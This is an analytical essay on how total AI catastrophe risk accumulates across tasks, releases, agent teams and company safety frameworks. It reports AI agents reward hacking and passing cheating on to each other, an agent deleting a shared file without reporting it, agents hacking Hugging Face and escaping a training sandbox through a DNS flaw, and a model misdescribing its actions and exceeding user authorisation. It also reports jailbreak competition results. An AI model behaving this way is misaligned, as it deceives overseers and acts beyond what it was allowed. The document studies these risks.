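The second case probably overstates the risk. Most people have little reason to run an old model when a stronger one is free, and defences against its known dangers improve. If the risk from each open model halved every quarter, the total at the original pace would be under 4%. But old models can become more capable after release. Kasirzadeh points out that people can add scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools) or give the model more computing time to work on an answer. A risk estimate made on the day of release may be too low for the same weights a year later.

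### One approved model, many tasks

Total risk can rise without any new release, as people use an existing model more. A developer approves a model once, and that approval covers the first thousand tasks and the next ten billion unless the developer's own rules require another assessment before wider deployment.

The chance of at least one failure in *N* tasks is about 1 − exp(−*Nq*), where *q* is the failure rate per task. If one task in ten million fails on average, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in a million tasks and 63% in ten million, and a failure is almost certain in a hundred million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If 700 million people each set ten tasks a week, the same failure rate would produce about 700 failures a week.

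Most failures do little harm, so going from failures to catastrophes takes one more number:

expected catastrophes = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that lead to catastrophe

If AI systems perform ten billion tasks a year, one task in a million fails, and one failure in ten million leads to catastrophe, there would be 10,000 failures a year and a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. The number of tasks and the failure rate can be measured, at least in principle, but there is hardly any evidence on how often a failure leads to catastrophe.

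A low failure rate is hard to measure. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce three million failures.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to a query, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Ordinary testing records only whether the model gave such an answer, but a model might refuse a request in every trial and still have a one in 100,000 chance of answering it.

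The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow with the set, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is regular enough to predict. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. For large *n*, it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* / *n*ᵝ

where *c* and β are positive constants. They fitted the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended the curve to larger numbers of queries. To take invented figures, suppose the left-hand side halves whenever *n* grows tenfold. If the most effective query in 100 works once in 100 million tries, the most effective in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Among 10,000 queries it works once in 100, and among 100,000 once in ten. Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought the model very safe.

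In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 queries for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, asking for instructions to make them. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety because they make a model look safer than it is. The method gave too low a figure in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

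They also forecast the probability of getting at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, each asked once. This probability can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one, because many tiny chances add up. In another experiment, the researchers studied bad choices that models make without anyone attacking them. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

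The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but popular models handle billions of queries a day. A more serious limitation is the assumption that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries. Attackers change their methods, and developers who trust a model more use it in new settings, so wider deployment often changes the kinds of tasks as well as their number. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. The decision to keep running it would then depend on how much it is used, whereas a single approval at launch sets no limit on use.

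In one public competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 AI models, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, for a total of 157,308 successes. Just 1,179 participants succeeded, about 133 times each on average, presumably because people who found an attack that worked used it again. Attempts like these are far from independent, and the average success rate is a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers can do.

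### What current cheating rates measure

The same tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks through reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected both count as cheating. The rates below come from Gray Swan, and InternetUA reported those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last column applies each rate to a million similar runs.

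| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected number in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 |

A customer who switched from Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra and then ran ten times as many tasks would see as much cheating as before. InternetUA also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. Their developers can't recall these models.

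None of these figures is a rate of catastrophe. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. That is a nuisance, but the other team can probably rebuild the file. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test.

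User reports give a rough idea of how severe the damage from misbehaving AI agents is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% a significant cost to fix, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model assigned the labels, and people are more likely to post about serious incidents than trivial ones. Even the harms in the worst category are far less severe than a catastrophe that ends human control over AI.

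Cheating could still be related to more serious failures. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it is a sign of worse to come when the stakes are higher. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model using unauthorised means could do particular harm in high-stakes work. A falling rate of cheating is good news if the underlying tendency is weakening, but less so if newer models have become better at recognising tests, as the small experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests they may have.

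### Copies that fail together

The chance of catastrophe depends on whether copies of a model fail independently or together. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is one a day in either case. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure but only about a one in ten million chance of ten or more. If they all fail under the same conditions, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day, and otherwise none do. Shared flaws therefore make catastrophe less likely when a single failure is enough to cause it, but far more likely when it takes many failures at once, for example because one copy acting alone would be easy to stop.

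Copies can fail together without any contact. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between services with limited capacity. It compared groups in which all nine agents saw the same number with groups in which each agent saw a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same numbers, and the agents in the models Sol and Gemini chose each service at nearly the same rate. The group results still differed markedly, with less capacity wasted when agents within a group saw different numbers.

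AI agents can pick up cheating from one another, so the failure rate of a single agent working alone doesn't predict how often a group will cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The effect also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,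 compared with 2% of the rest.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

Groups can also behave worse when every member is trying to cooperate. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found this in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

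With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap seemed to grow with capability on this task, but not on a second one, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and still attract views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The gap on one task is therefore a poor guide to the gap on another, and tests of a single agent do not reveal either.

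Diffusion of responsibility was the main explanation on the sepsis task. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and less likely to fix it when they did see that it would harm patients. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, a single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

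Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, and most of the recommender teams close to it. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and business. Still, it means a developer can estimate a model's risk correctly for single agents and be wrong about the same model in a team.

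Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people and have to share something. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models in each of four environments, and compared teams in which everyone had their own agent with a single agent acting for everyone. The gaps were largest in an environment where researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. There, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

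Larger teams made this worse. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In another environment, agents placed group orders and bookings for users, one of whom had a particular request. In at least 94% of cases, someone sent the request to the agent completing the order, but it was in that agent's working context in time in only 47 to 67%. When a simple rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again.

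These coordination failures led to unfinished jobs, late appointments and wrong orders. Paliskara and colleagues argue that miscoordination and conflict between agents also carry some chance of catastrophe, though their experiments do not measure it. The results cast doubt on estimating total risk by multiplying a single agent's failure rate by the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so any risk from interactions could grow much faster than the number of copies. But most agents will never interact, and good rules for those that do can remove much of the problem.

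### Models that are each below the threshold

Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about company safety frameworks. She analysed the first version of Anthropic's framework, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that was directly caused by an AI model and would not have happened without it. Because this definition centres on one model, each model in a family could fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk even if their combined risk exceeds it.

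This can happen through simple addition. Ten models with an independent risk of 0.9% each would all pass a 1% threshold, but their total risk would be 8.6%. Her two scenarios involve more than addition. In one, attackers combine models that are each safe alone. Srinivasan and colleagues cite experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models completed harmful tasks that neither could reliably do by itself. Then the risk of the pair exceeds the sum of the separate risks, and testing each model separately will miss the extra risk, however careful the tests are.

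In her other, slower scenario, automation spreads through many parts of society and its effects accumulate into a catastrophe, although no single system ever posed a catastrophic threat. It would be hard to say which release caused it, or which one a developer should have held back. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact, but she doubts that their results would transfer easily to the real world and advises against relying on simulators alone.

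## Which unit of risk AI companies and laws use

Kasirzadeh was writing about the first version of Anthropic's safety framework. The company has since rewritten it and now assesses the risk from all its public models together. Most other rules for AI developers still apply to one model, one deployment or one incident. None of the main ones limits total risk over a year or the whole dangerous period.

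The companies also avoid numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. Both are much less exact than the limit of 0.5% per release in the earlier examples, so a company could accept more risk than before without breaking its own rules.

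### Anthropic: from one model to all deployed models

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The safeguards required depended on the model's capabilities, so the unit of risk was one model. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment and introduced Risk Reports. Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to publish one "every 3-6 months". Each report covers "all publicly deployed models" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report.

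This is a better unit for assessing total risk, because an overall assessment should catch models that each pass a threshold but together exceed it. But the policy does not set a maximum. Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the policy does not specify the period an estimate should cover or call for adding the estimates from successive reports. Suppose each report put the overall risk at 0.5%. If that meant the risk over the six months until the next report, ten reports would imply a total risk of 4.9% over five years. If the reports came every three months and each gave the same figure for the period until the next, the five-year total would be 9.5%. If 0.5%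 instead meant the risk over the whole time the models would be in use, adding the estimates would count some of the risk twice.

The new policy also changed what triggers an assessment. From October 2024, Anthropic had to do a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. In the policy's illustration of ordinary progress, it grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold increase takes seven or eight months. At double that rate of progress, it takes less than four months, so a faster developer had to assess its models more often.

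Risk Reports come out on a regular schedule instead, so a developer working twice as fast makes twice as much progress between reports. Anthropic partly makes up for this by doing a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

The policy has one aim that covers the whole transition. Its recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to "keep catastrophic risks reliably low through a period of rapid advances". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

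### OpenAI: one deployment at a time

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for "a given deployment" are good enough. The framework requires a new decision for every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, for significant new agents and for major changes to an existing model's deployment, such as letting people download its weights. User growth is not among the examples, so the original approval would still stand unless OpenAI decided its earlier reports no longer applied.

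When deciding, the group considers the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause severe harm and the strength of the safeguards. It also considers the risk from other companies' deployments, but the framework does not require it to add up the risk from all of OpenAI's own deployments.

OpenAI also limits the dangers it tracks most closely to those whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or can no longer prevent it. An engineered pandemic fits this criterion, but Kasirzadeh's scenario of harm that builds up slowly across many systems does not.

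In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It also works model by model. If the remaining risk from a model is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. The company must also write down the conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might stop holding. In principle this could lead it to reconsider a model whose use had grown enormously, but OpenAI is not required to count growth as one of these conditions.

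OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review must examine both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough. The same model therefore faces several decisions, which matters because much can happen before release. OpenAI once used 10,000 agents together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. In the second stage, a model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

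Unlike approval, monitoring continues for as long as the model runs. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors all frontier-model use in its research and all staff use of models with tools. Because this kind of monitoring grows with the number of tasks, it reduces risk even when the company makes no new decision. However, the company still cannot tell from monitoring when the remaining risk has added up to too much.

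Other developers mostly use the same unit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose policies contain capability thresholds. Google DeepMind compares each model with its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to decide which protections that model needs.

### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single event. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company uses to comply with the act, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Ten incidents with 40 deaths each would kill 400 people without any reaching that threshold. This is a smaller problem for the catastrophes that matter most here, since an event that ended human control over AI would certainly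 count. The law's main weakness as a limit on total risk is that it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but lets them decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

A company that signs the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if the model's risks meet them. The unit of risk is the individual model.

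In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that companies start from an explicit level of risk. For example, a rule could say that an AI system must not increase, by more than a set number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This rule states a probability, but it limits the increase from one system and specifies no time period. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide releases directly, so companies should use them to set capability thresholds and rely mainly on those thresholds. They also argued that regulators should eventually define the acceptable level of risk.

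Aviation regulators limit risk per unit of exposure. They want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, so anyone who knows how many hours people will fly can work out the total. Nobody can work out a total from an AI company's promise to minimise risk sufficiently.

| Rule | Unit | What can grow without breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | One model | The number of models |
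| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | All public models on one date | The risk itself, if Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | One deployment | The number of deployments and the use of each |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | One model | The number of models |
| California's SB 53 | One incident | The number of smaller incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | One model | The number of models |

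### Baselines that move with competitors

Companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. The baseline can be a world without advanced AI. OpenAI uses something like this when it asks whether a model helps a novice more than the tools available in 2021 would have. But the baseline can also be the models competitors have already released, in which case it rises whenever a competitor becomes less careful.

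OpenAI's framework says the company may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

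Anthropic gives a fuller justification, arguing that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. If it relies on such an argument when risk across the industry is high, it must compare itself with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

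Anthropic also promises to delay development when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors have such models under strong safeguards, until it meets a similar standard itself. If a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic may still choose to pause, but its policy doesn't require it to.

The argument works best for misuse and is less convincing for accidents. Someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model gains less from a second model with the same weakness. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a summary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users. If a second company copies a rival's weak safeguards, its own users face the extra risk too. The same applies to a model that escapes human control,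 since one company's system failing does not prevent another's from failing.

GovAI also warns in its summary that a company can easily misjudge how capable a competitor's model is or how well the competitor protects it. Standards could then fall suddenly if one careless developer prompts many others to relax their safeguards at once. They could also fall gradually, through what GovAI calls a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase in risk is too small to notice.

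OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival should prevent the slow version, but only if OpenAI judges the rival correctly. Suppose two companies take turns releasing a model, one each quarter, and the newest model determines the annual risk, which starts at 0.5%. Each company overestimates its rival's risk by 15%, so it accepts a model that is 10% riskier than the rival's last one while believing its own is safer. After five years and twenty releases, the annual risk has reached 3.4%, and the total over the period is 7.6%. If both companies had made the same mistake but compared every model with the original level, the annual risk would have stayed at 0.55% and the total would have been 2.7%.

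Even if no one makes a mistake, a marginal baseline makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the total risk. If five companies each contribute a 1% risk, each can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the other four.

### How often companies release models

None of these rules limits the number of releases, so the actual pace matters. In 2025 Anthropic released seven Claude models: 3.7 Sonnet in February, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. By early December 2026 it had released at least ten more: Opus 4.6, 4.7, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos Preview. At that rate, a Risk Report published every three to six months would cover roughly three to five new models.

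The count for OpenAI depends more on which models one includes. Its main language models in 2025, excluding smaller and specialised versions, were GPT-4.5 in February, GPT-4.1 and o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. It released at least six models between September and early December 2026, but these were versions of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, including cheaper ones and one for the life sciences, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

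More releases do not necessarily mean more risk, because each may be a smaller step. They are also not good evidence of risk compensation. In April 2025, OpenAI attributed its ability to deploy better models "more often than ever" to advances in reasoning that had reduced the training they needed, not to better safety. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up with the faster pace, along with occasional slower, more thorough checks.

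### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that companies don't simply release as fast as they can. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced in August, was part of the same response. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

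OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger levels.

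The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that matches internet names with addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

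OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause. The model had fallen short of the company's standard on two kinds of test, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

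Here a limit per release worked as intended, because OpenAI shelved a model that failed to meet it. But such a limit does not reduce the number of attempts, and by December Gray Swan was testing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It also does not bind competitors. On the day OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which, 吕 reports, was at least 30% faster than its predecessor and up to 30% cheaper per task. The release was not careless, since Anthropic gave the model cyber safeguards it had previously kept for stronger models, but cheaper tasks usually lead to more tasks, which add exposure.

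A standard for each model should work as it did for the first Astra model, where a threshold delayed the release without ruling it out. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached that level, slowed its work, strengthened its safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

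The pauses lasted about 25 days combined, which would make little difference to the total risk in the earlier example. If the developer with four releases a year lost that much time every year, it would make between 18 and 19 releases in five years instead of 20, and its total risk over that period would fall from 9.5% to 8.9%. A pause reduces total risk much more if researchers use it to make every later release safer, as OpenAI said it was trying to do.

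In November OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't tell by how much from the release dates alone, because they don't know what schedule the company would otherwise have kept.

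## The argument that a faster passage lowers total risk

In the estimate for OpenAI's pauses, delay lowered the total risk slightly because the estimate counted only the risk from releases and ended on a fixed date. If the danger instead ends once technology reaches a certain level, delay doesn't reduce the number of releases, and it leaves the world exposed to existing dangers for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue from this second case that people who care about humanity's long-run survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

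The argument is about technology as a whole, including nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, but also vaccines and other inventions that protect people. Its basic version assumes that all technology speeds up together.

### Adding up risk level by level

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. One would normally add up the hazard year by year to get the area *X*. But as long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes each level exactly once, so one can also add up the hazard level by level. The time spent at each level is 1 divided by the speed of progress there, which gives:

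*X* = ∫ (hazard at level *A* ÷ speed at level *A*) d*A*

The sign ∫ means a sum over all the levels. Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of levels makes the area smaller. This is true even where the hazard is rising, provided the world was going to pass through those levels anyway.

Suppose technology goes through three stages of ten years each, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% a year, and the world is safe afterwards. The total risk is 6.8%. At double speed each stage lasts five years, and the total risk is 3.4%. The risk in the first decade rises from 1.0% to 3.0%, because the second stage starts five years sooner. The slower world's cumulative risk stays lower until the end of year 15, so anyone who compared the two worlds after ten years would wrongly conclude that speed had increased the total risk.

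A faster passage lowers total risk only if the later stages come earlier too. If one advance comes early and the next keeps its old date, the world spends longer at the more dangerous level. Suppose a new AI model raises the hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. Launching it six months early, without also moving up its successor, adds about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. This could happen to a company that rushes out one model and then has to wait for chips or permits.

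### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example in which the hazard today is 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure, and for now rises by 2% a year as technology advances. The chance of surviving in the long run is about 65%. They then imagine technology jumping ahead by ten years overnight. The world skips ten years of hazard, which reduces the area by

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.011

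The chance of survival is therefore multiplied by exp(0.011), or 1.011, and rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain from ten years of progress in every field, because the hazard in those years is low. The gain would be much larger where the hazard is high. In Gan's scenario for AI, which has a 25% chance of survival, the state risk rises from about 0.002 a month at the start to 0.6 a month at the end. If researchers learned nothing in the meantime, a year's delay at the start would lower the chance of survival only to 24.3%, while a month's delay at the end would lower it to 14%. Hurrying through the early levels therefore reduces state risk much less than hurrying through the last stretch, where Gan also places most of the transition risk.

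### When the steps are dangerous

Speed may be dangerous if the risk comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard proportional to speed^ζ, where ζ (zeta) is how strongly the hazard responds to speed. At double speed the hazard is 2^ζ times as high, but the world spends half as long at each level, so *X* is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). The table shows how doubling the speed changes a total risk of 9.5%.

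| ζ | Hazard per year | Time spent | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | half | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | half | 6.8% |
| 1 | 2 times | half | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | half | 13.2% |
| 2 | 4 times | half | 18.1% |

Acceleration lowers the total if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1.

At ζ = 1, the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on what else is happening at the time, so five experiments in one year are as dangerous as five experiments in five years. The economist Chad Jones makes this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model of technology and in his later model of AI risk, so in both models the speed of progress has no effect on total risk.

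A ζ above 1 is plausible when developers need time to learn from one step before they take the next. In the earlier example, where accidents take a year to discover, doubling the pace raised total risk from 3.6% to 4.7%, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.4. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value open, and it may well differ between technologies.

### What a fixed tolerance implies

The paper does not model developers with a fixed risk tolerance, so applying its formula to them is an inference. A developer that always runs the same risk per year behaves as if ζ were 0. In the twenty-release example, that developer doubled its pace with the same care and ended with a total risk of 4.9% instead of 9.5%, and the whole reduction came from the safety gain, not from the speed.

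A developer that always runs the same risk per capability step behaves as if ζ were 1. Its total risk stays at 9.5% at any speed, so it loses the whole safety gain but adds no further risk by moving faster.

With a fixed risk per release, changing speed leaves total risk the same only if the number of releases per step also stays the same. Suppose the developer doubles its speed and also starts releasing two versions at each step, both at the old risk of 0.5%. It then makes four times as many releases a year for half as long. The total risk over forty releases is 18.2%, as if ζ were 2.

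These totals leave out the state risk that builds up while the developer works. This risk could come from AI systems already in use, or from pandemics and nuclear war if advanced AI would help prevent them. The next table adds a state risk of 1% or 3% a year to the example and assumes it disappears when the developer reaches the final capability level.

| What the developer does | Years | Total with 1% state risk a year | Total with 3% state risk a year |
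|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on without the safety gain | 5 | 14.0% | 22.1% |
| Keeps the gain as lower risk | 5 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Takes less care and doubles the pace | 2.5 | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| Takes the same care and doubles the pace | 2.5 | 7.2% | 11.8% |

Doubling the pace with the same care is now the best choice in both columns. Compared with keeping the gain, taking less care adds about 5 percentage points of risk from releases but avoids two and a half years of state risk. It therefore lowers the total only if the state risk is above roughly 2% a year, which is twenty times the Stern Review's figure. Someone who thinks the AI systems already in use are that dangerous has a reason to favour speed even if it means taking less care, but only if the next systems would remove the danger.

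### Stopping and slowing

If all the risk comes from taking steps, stopping altogether is the safest course because the world never reaches the remaining levels, whereas slowing down only delays them. If the developer with twenty releases stops for good after ten, its total risk is 4.9%. If it instead halves its pace, it makes the same twenty releases over ten years, and the total is still 9.5%. With a ζ of 0.5, slowing to a quarter of the old speed would raise the total to about 18%. The total can therefore keep rising as progress slows, then drop sharply if progress stops completely.

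A temporary pause counts as slowing, because the same steps follow when it ends. In this model, a pause helps only if something other than the level of technology improves in the meantime.

Stopping technological progress is not safe if existing technology is dangerous, because the hazard then stays above zero forever and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. In the December 2025 version of their paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, they write that stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks".

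The benefit of going on can take a very long time to appear, though. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the case for speeding through probably fails if the peak risk ahead is high enough. Suppose that stopping would leave a hazard of 0.01% a year, while going on would carry a 20% risk and then bring complete safety. The risk from stopping would take about 2,200 years to add up to 20%. Going on still gives the better chance of surviving forever, but people who care mainly about the next few centuries would be safer stopping, if the world could stop.

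### The speed that minimises risk

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper alone in 2019, and it has changed a good deal since. In the December 2024 version, he and Trammell called the trade-off between technological progress and survival "typically illusory". They concluded that faster progress normally lowers state risk but can raise or lower transition risk.

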